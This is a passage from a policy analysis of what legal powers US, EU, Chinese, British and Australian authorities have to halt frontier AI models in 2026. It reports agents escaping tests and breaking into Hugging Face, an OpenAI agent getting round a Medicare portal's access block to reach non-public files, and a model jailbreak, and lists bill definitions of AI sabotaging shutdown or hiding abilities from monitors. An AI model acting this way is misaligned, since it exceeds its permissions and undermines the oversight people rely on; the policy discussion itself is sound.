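The government's authority was also high in practice, however a court might have ruled. The threat of prosecution was enough to make Anthropic comply, though the company objected publicly. The order has since worked as a threat against other labs. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary testing arrangements in a June executive order. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners,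 at the government's request.

The government was weakest at spotting the problem itself. Commerce's testers had examined Fable before its release, and officials had let the release go ahead. Kessler insisted that the later decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but officials acted only after Amazon and other companies contacted them. Amazon may have been responding to a request, since a source told Politico that officials had asked it for feedback on the model. Even so, the government relied on a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic to report a problem that could hurt that investment, and it can't count on that happening every time.

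The administration's motives are harder to judge. It was already quarrelling with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. The administration and Anthropic also had a security dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. This makes it less likely that officials acted purely out of spite, but it also suggests that the jailbreak was partly an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration,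 said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

The administration also had reasons to keep the ban short. A long one might have damaged confidence in American AI companies, and politicians in France and Britain were already arguing that their countries relied too heavily on technology that Washington could switch off.

The order covered access to two versions of one model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the order did not require the company to stop training new ones. It interfered with internal work for two weeks because foreign staff could not use the restricted models without a licence. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the people best able to fix the flaw. But a licence requirement for foreigners gave Commerce no direct way to stop American staff from training a more capable successor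 on Anthropic's own servers.

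## Does any US law let officials stop a model before it is trained or released?

As of early December 2026, no US law clearly lets officials stop a frontier model from being trained or released because its safeguards are inadequate. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export law and came three days after Anthropic released them. Officials otherwise have voluntary agreements, state reporting rules, a few older powers that might apply to AI, and the threat of another export order.

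| Instrument | Can an official use it to order a halt? |
| --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | No. Labs may offer models for testing before release |
| Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No. Testing is voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No. Labs promise controls and audits |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Indirectly, through a lawsuit or settlement over an unfair or deceptive practice |
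| California's SB 53 | No. The state can fine a lab that breaks its own published rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | No. It takes effect in January 2027 and resembles SB 53 |
| Defense Production Act | Possibly, but nobody has tried |
| Export controls | Yes for foreign access, on disputed legal authority |

### Voluntary testing

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs security agencies to design a voluntary framework with the labs. A lab that takes part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. If testers found a serious problem on day 20, they could tell the lab, but nothing in the order would let them extend the 30 days or forbid the release.

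The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

The testing period was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

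Trump also ruled out using this section of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), reads this as reinforcing the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later one leaves intact whatever powers agencies hold under other laws. Lutnick relied on such powers for the order against Anthropic.

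The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, is similarly limited because it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The center may learn a good deal about a model before the public does, but a bad test result stops a release only if the lab agrees or another official finds a legal power to block it.

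### The White House Accord

On 29 September, during OpenAI's second halt, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

The companies promised four layers of control. A lab monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The committee might decide that fixing a problem requires a halt, but the accord leaves that choice to the lab's own directors and creates no new regulatory requirements.

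Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories' statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

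A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to build on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The task force's leaders still warned labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Visa applications submitted by an Anthropic test model prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

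Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If labs report honestly, officials may no longer have to depend on a phone call from a company like Amazon. The system would give the government more information but no new power to issue orders.

### Promises a lab can break

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. This power could reach further than the accord. If a lab told customers it would withhold any model above a certain level of danger and then sold one anyway, the FTC could accuse it of deception and ask a court to stop the practice. The same reasoning might apply to a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but never set up the controls.

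An FTC settlement can require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled a case over its use of customers' pictures and had to delete the face-recognition models it had built from them. This requirement went further than the June order, which left the weights of Fable and Mythos on Anthropic's servers.

Still, the power is poorly suited to an emergency, because cases usually take months or years and the commission would need to show deception or an unfair practice, not just that a model was dangerous. A lab can also avoid a charge of deception by promising very little, or by openly withdrawing a promise before it has to be kept, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites reports that the commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may be punished as a result, but the investigation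 began after the harm was done.

California's SB 53 also relies on labs' own promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a lab's failure to follow its own framework. A lab whose framework included a firm duty to pause could therefore face a fine for continuing. But the lab writes the framework and can revise it, and no California official can use SB 53 to order a pause that the framework doesn't contain.

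In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi sees a further weakness: Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy for its real decisions. OpenAI has split its documents in a similar way. A state can enforce only the commitments a lab makes in the framework it writes for the law.

New York came closer to an actual ban on release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says both states' laws already require safety frameworks and system cards, and it also calls for regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

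### Could the president use an emergency power?

Lawyers at LawAI and elsewhere have examined whether older statutes could let officials stop a model before it is trained or released. They most often discuss the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make labs report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

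To stop a training run, a president would need a different part of the act, the power to allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the president could reserve scarce AI chips or data centres for defence work and leave a lab with too few for its next model. Unlike the export order, this would limit training directly, including training by American staff.

Using the Defense Production Act to stop a model would also be legally risky. Congress wrote the act mainly to help the country get more of what it needs in a crisis, and a court might well reject its use to prevent something from being made. When the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic in February 2026, it wanted to force the company to supply its models without restrictions on military use, which is almost the opposite of a halt. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

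The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is another candidate. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can use it to block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. That might cover foreign customers, but the president could block little in a domestic training run that uses American money and chips. The statute also exempts much of the trade in information. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would not read it broadly for AI either.

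These powers are probably more useful for threatening labs than for issuing orders. A lab deciding whether to defy the president would have to consider how long a court would take to rule, as well as its own chances of winning.

### When a voluntary request has a threat behind it

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do and then, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. The company had told officials which partners were taking part. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling this a "short-term step" and reports that the company considered it the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

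No law required OpenAI to agree. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet either, because Trump's order had given officials until the start of August to design it. But Fable was still offline, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. A limited launch would delay some sales for a few weeks, whereas an export order could cut off every customer in the world for as long as the government liked.

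It's impossible to say how much the threat mattered, because OpenAI also wanted to help shape the government's process for future releases and might have agreed anyway. But Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), a legal commentary, is right to put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing a framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

Michael made the threat explicit in October. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As proof that the government would act, he said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. By Anthropic's account, the order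 came more than four hours after the first demand, so Michael was either counting from a later refusal or exaggerating.

A request like this suits a government that wants a quick result, because it needs no rule-making and a lab that complies has no order to challenge in court. It can therefore achieve things that a judge might not have allowed, which is also the main argument against it.

The threat is much weaker before release. Officials know when a lab plans to launch a product, but they may not know when it starts a training run. An export order would also do less damage to a lab with nothing on sale yet, although it could still keep foreign staff away from the weights. Michael has little enthusiasm for rules that apply before release. In September he contrasted them with enforcing existing laws when products cause problems, and said of the Hugging Face break-in, "I don't know what kind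 of regulation would stop that", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

### What Congress is considering

Several proposals would replace this improvised system with a statute:

| Proposal | What officials could stop | What would trigger it | Last reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use of a model | A serious incident | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
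| Senate negotiators' draft | Release | A finding that the model is unsafe | No text published by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing directly | None | Introduced in the House, 23 July; sponsor hoped for a November hearing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development generally | The law itself | Introduced in September |
| Amodei's principles | Training, deployment and some internal use | Dangerous abilities without matching safeguards | Outline published 30 November |

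None of them had become law when Amodei published his outline. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill, has the most detailed stopping power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in response to increasingly capable agents, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's models, according to Mandiner's Hungarian news report *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

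Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order any of these steps, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

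- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

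The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied the order would risk fines of up to $20 million a day. If Anthropic had ignored such an order for the 18 days that Fable was offline, the fines could have reached $360 million, which a company worth about a trillion dollars might decide to pay. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

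This is a much better procedure than Anthropic got in June, but the bill might not have covered either of the year's best-known cases. The Fable jailbreak let people misuse a model, which doesn't obviously fit any of the four definitions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in training or under test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. But the bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A literal reading could exclude an unreleased model, and even a new model in its first year of sales. The secretary could adjust these definitions by rule.

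The bill does not explicitly give officials the power to stop training. One of its better ideas is a set of measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take these steps when there was credible evidence of a risk. This would partly provide what Rasser (2026) calls for in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

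Senate negotiators have discussed a power that would apply earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. In September the senators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

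The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, is mainly about disclosure. It would require labs to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have made large labs hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, split that draft into 11 bills and hoped Congress could combine them for a floor vote in December.

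The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. During the freeze, states could not have created their own veto over training, and the federal law would not have contained one.

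Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, and would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The pause would apply to every American lab at once, so none would fall behind another, but it couldn't stop a lab in China. The sponsors would also have to define when a model had surpassed human abilities, which is hard because models already do so in some subjects but not in others.

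### Amodei's five principles

On 10 June, two days before Commerce acted against Fable, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan at the time to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. A proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier would not have let an evaluator block anything.

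In November Amodei extended the idea to training in a set of five principles. The first would require labs to assess risks before training or internal use as well as before release. The second would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and give them authority to block unsafe ones. Another would require embedded evaluators. The other two would create the most unusual powers.

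One proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a more capable new model to help build its successors. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would limit a lab to about six rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait to about four.

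That is still a fast pace if each round brings a large improvement. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says that nothing in the proposal would keep AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He has a point, but a fixed wait has a great practical advantage because no official has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Inspectors would need to know only when training ended and what the lab then did with the model, though the latter would be hard to check without people or monitoring inside the lab.

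The other would let authorities block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Of the detailed proposals, this comes closest to giving officials the power they now lack. Its effect would depend on who sets the limits and who measures the safeguards. Zvi supports the tests and audits but doubts that they will be backed by any real enforcement, and wants Anthropic to explain how they would be.

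Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He liked the essay, but says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. This is a serious reason to doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Amodei has since promised to make advocating for the principles one of his top priorities, so his critics will be able to check fairly soon whether the company's lobbyists advocate for them too.

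### Should officials have this power?

The oldest objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear and of encouraging state laws that hurt start-ups. Michael suspects labs of something similar when they ask the government to restrain them so that their rivals don't get ahead.

The usual reply to the worry about start-ups is that the proposals exempt small companies. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These thresholds largely answer the worry, but a new lab with billions from investors and no product could train a dangerous model without falling under the act.

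Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a version of the objection that seems more serious. They warn of "safety-washing", in which labs continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. Anthropic's support for the October draft makes this version more believable than Sacks's, because a company that wanted strict rules to crush its rivals would be unlikely to lobby for weak ones. Amodei insists that compliance shouldn't protect a lab from lawsuits, and such a rule would help a little by making the approval worth less.

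The Cato Institute worries more about the government than about the labs. It argues that the executive branch can already punish an AI company without publishing a reason or meeting any fixed standard. A president could call a model dangerous when the real objection was that it was "too woke" or spread what officials considered misinformation. Cato sees this as a threat to free speech because people use AI models to write and to find information.

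One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order, so Cato overstates its case when it claims that companies have no way to challenge such decisions in court. But the restriction ended before any judge could rule, so Cato's criticism is fair in practice. It is also a better argument against the present arrangement than against a new law such as the Kill Switch Act, which would require a specific kind of incident, a report to Congress and a route to an appeals court. A general power to block "unsafe" releases would be easier to abuse, especially if "unsafe" could include what a model writes about politics.

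Officials may also lack the knowledge to use such a power well. Westover and Sheffield argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict what a model might do. OpenAI was slow to understand its own agents before the Hugging Face break-in, which supports their argument. More money would fill part of this gap in knowledge. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, and licensed outside testers could add expertise. But officials would still face scientific uncertainty. That favours rules that don't depend on a precise forecast, such as a waiting period or a ban on training until a lab has fixed a known security hole.

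Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm, partly because the government might do it badly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues recommend preparing now with measures that would be worthwhile anyway, including more transparency and better verification technology. If the danger from automated AI research then passed a set threshold, the government would push labs to move resources from the riskiest research into safer work. This is a sensible way to build knowledge before using it, but it leaves the government with no firm way to slow development if the danger arrives before that knowledge is in place.

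President Trump has called some warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "scam". Before signing the June executive order, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back AI Executive Order Setting 30-Day Voluntary Safety Review*. Amodei replies that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would preserve that lead and give American labs time to be careful. Zvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

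Trump's administration was willing to remove one company's models in June, so he doesn't oppose every stop. But a law that only allowed officials to halt training would achieve little if the president didn't want them to use it. A mandatory waiting period would depend less on his judgment because labs would have to obey it without an order, although federal officials would probably still have to enforce it. Trump could also veto such a law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

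## What can Europe, China and other governments stop?

Most frontier labs are American, so most governments have to deal with models that foreign companies build abroad. They can keep a model out of their market or fine a lab that does business there, but they can't easily halt its research. The European Union has the strongest legal powers over foreign models, but by early December 2026 it had used them only to ask questions. China has much tighter control over its own labs but is not publicly known to have used it to stop a frontier training run.

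### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office supervises compliance.

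| Power | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test it, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Ask a developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Urgent interim measures (July 2026 regulation) | Keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin |
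| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has strong powers to inspect a lab. *Article 91* of the Act lets it request any information it needs to check compliance, and *Article 92* lets it investigate a serious risk after an alert from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows testers to get a model's weights and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make a lab turn off logging of what the testers do.

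Under *Article 93*, the Commission may only "request" that a lab withdraw a model. A lab that refuses risks a fine under *Article 101*, which could reach €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in annual sales. Before imposing the fine, the Commission has to send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The lab could leave the model on sale in the meantime.

Interim measures are quicker. The July regulation lets the Commission order them when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission also needs initial evidence that the lab has broken the Act, though failing to reduce a serious risk could itself be a breach. This power is the closest European counterpart to the American order against Fable 5, and the Commission could use it before a release. However, it may have a legal weakness.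 The power to order a ban appears in the Commission's own procedural regulation, while Article 93 of the Act refers to requests. A lab could argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislature had not granted.

The EU has since amended the Act in a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delayed rules include one requiring high-risk systems to have a stop function. The powers over general-purpose models in Articles 91 to 93 remain in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted before the package passed that the delay would not affect these articles, and the Commission's consolidated text of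 27 July marks no changes to them.

### What Brussels has done so far

The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* says the safety questions went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers.

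On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the labs had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that these did not give her officials an overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

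The labs' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. It had not fined a lab or restricted a model.

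The European Commission's detailed questions came three and a half months after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the US government took Fable 5 offline in about a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August and OpenAI had already shut down the models responsible. But the Commission's usual method is also slow. It says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

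The Commission also has few enforcement staff. The technology news site TNW puts the enforcement unit at 36 people, and Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who wanted the Commission to act early because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six-month period ends at the start of February 2027.

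The Commission has made more progress in getting access to models. By May 2026, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The EU's cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra (TNW, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

### A model that never leaves the lab

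The AI Act applies to any model a lab offers to European customers, wherever the lab trained it. It is much less clear whether the Act applies to a model that only the lab's own staff use, which *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls an open question.

The argument that the Act covers internal use rests on its definitions. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union", which could include a lab giving a new model to staff in a European office. Commission guidelines also count use in a company's internal processes as placing a model on the market. The Act's introductory text exempts some purely internal uses, but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, argues that labs build their internal models into working systems, so those models count as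 placed on the market.

But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo concludes that internal deployment is probably covered unless its only purpose is scientific research. That exception could be very large, because labs want their best unreleased models mainly to help with AI research. A court would have to decide whether research meant to produce a commercial model counts as scientific.

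Even Pistillo's reading requires some link to Europe. If a lab trains a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco use it, there is hardly any link, and the Commission would struggle to regulate the model directly.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Either approach would let the Commission punish a lab after an escape, but not halt the tests beforehand.

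The Commission has some indirect influence over training. Developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Those who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains this promise, and Meta refused to sign. So the Commission can ask a lab during training why it thinks the risks are acceptable. But the lab decides whether they are, and Article 93 doesn't list halting training among the measures the Commission may request.

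### China's control of its own labs

Chinese companies need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under rules from 2023, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The registration works like a licence because a company can't launch until officials have accepted its filing. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and services offered to the public must use only registered models. The registered-model requirement shuts out American models, which the main American labs already don't offer in China.

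China has mostly used this control to police content and consumer products. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products. Chinese companies can also restrict their products together. During the university entrance exams that June, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all disabled features that answer questions from photographs, to prevent cheating. Nobody published an order, and disabling one feature for a few hours is a small step, so this is better evidence that the companies can coordinate than that they would be willing to halt research.

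The registration rules share a gap with European law. They exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they give the regulator no clear power over training or internal use. But the Chinese state can pressure a company in many other ways, including through funding, data-centre approvals and direct instructions to executives. A Chinese lab would find it much harder than Anthropic did to keep a model running while it waited for a formal order. China could therefore probably stop a domestic training run if its leaders wanted to.

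China's leaders have shown little interest in American proposals to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

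This reply is understandable because Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy, so his plan looks to Beijing like a request to stay behind. But Guo rejected the American framing, not every possible limit on AI, and what the two governments might agree to is a separate question.

### Britain can test but not stop

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models by agreement with the labs, often before release. It has had better access than most governments. In May 2026, when the EU was still asking about Mythos, the institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder.

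The institute has no legal power to demand a model for testing or block its release. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its findings can help a lab fix these weaknesses, but the institute can only advise against a release. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly delayed the bill.

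Voluntary testing may work partly because the institute can't forbid a release, which gives labs less reason to hide weaknesses from it. The EU's failure to get access to Mythos in May is only weak evidence for this, because the EU's powers weren't yet enforceable then and its agency later got access to Mythos 5. A testing body with legal powers might learn just as much, particularly if labs had to give it access.

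Britain has an advantage over most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could pass a law binding the people who work there. Google could respond by moving projects to California, but moving hundreds of specialised researchers would take time.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia had no part in training or testing the OpenAI agent that entered one of its government systems. On 18 June 2026 the agent was researching public spending on medicines and used a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around this. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached non-public files. OpenAI says these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence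 of access to patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. It sent the notice to a general public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week earlier. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company took "way too long".

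The damage was small, as ministers said, but the breach showed how little a government can do about a model that nobody has released in its country. The agent reached Australia over the internet, so an Australian ban on selling it would have made no difference. The government couldn't have ordered a stop in June because it didn't yet know about the breach. It also had little to threaten OpenAI with afterwards. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that the federal police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

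In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans mandatory safety standards, mandatory incident reporting within a time limit, and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from those penalties. Ministers are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. The Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, from Computertrends, adds that open-weight models would need evaluation too and that the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents.

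A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay between August and September, but not the two months before OpenAI noticed the breach. The proposed criminal offence might do more, because it would give a lab a reason to contain its agents before anything happened. Australia could enforce it against a company with local customers and staff, but enforcing it against a foreign lab that did no business there would be very hard.

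### Blocking a service in one country

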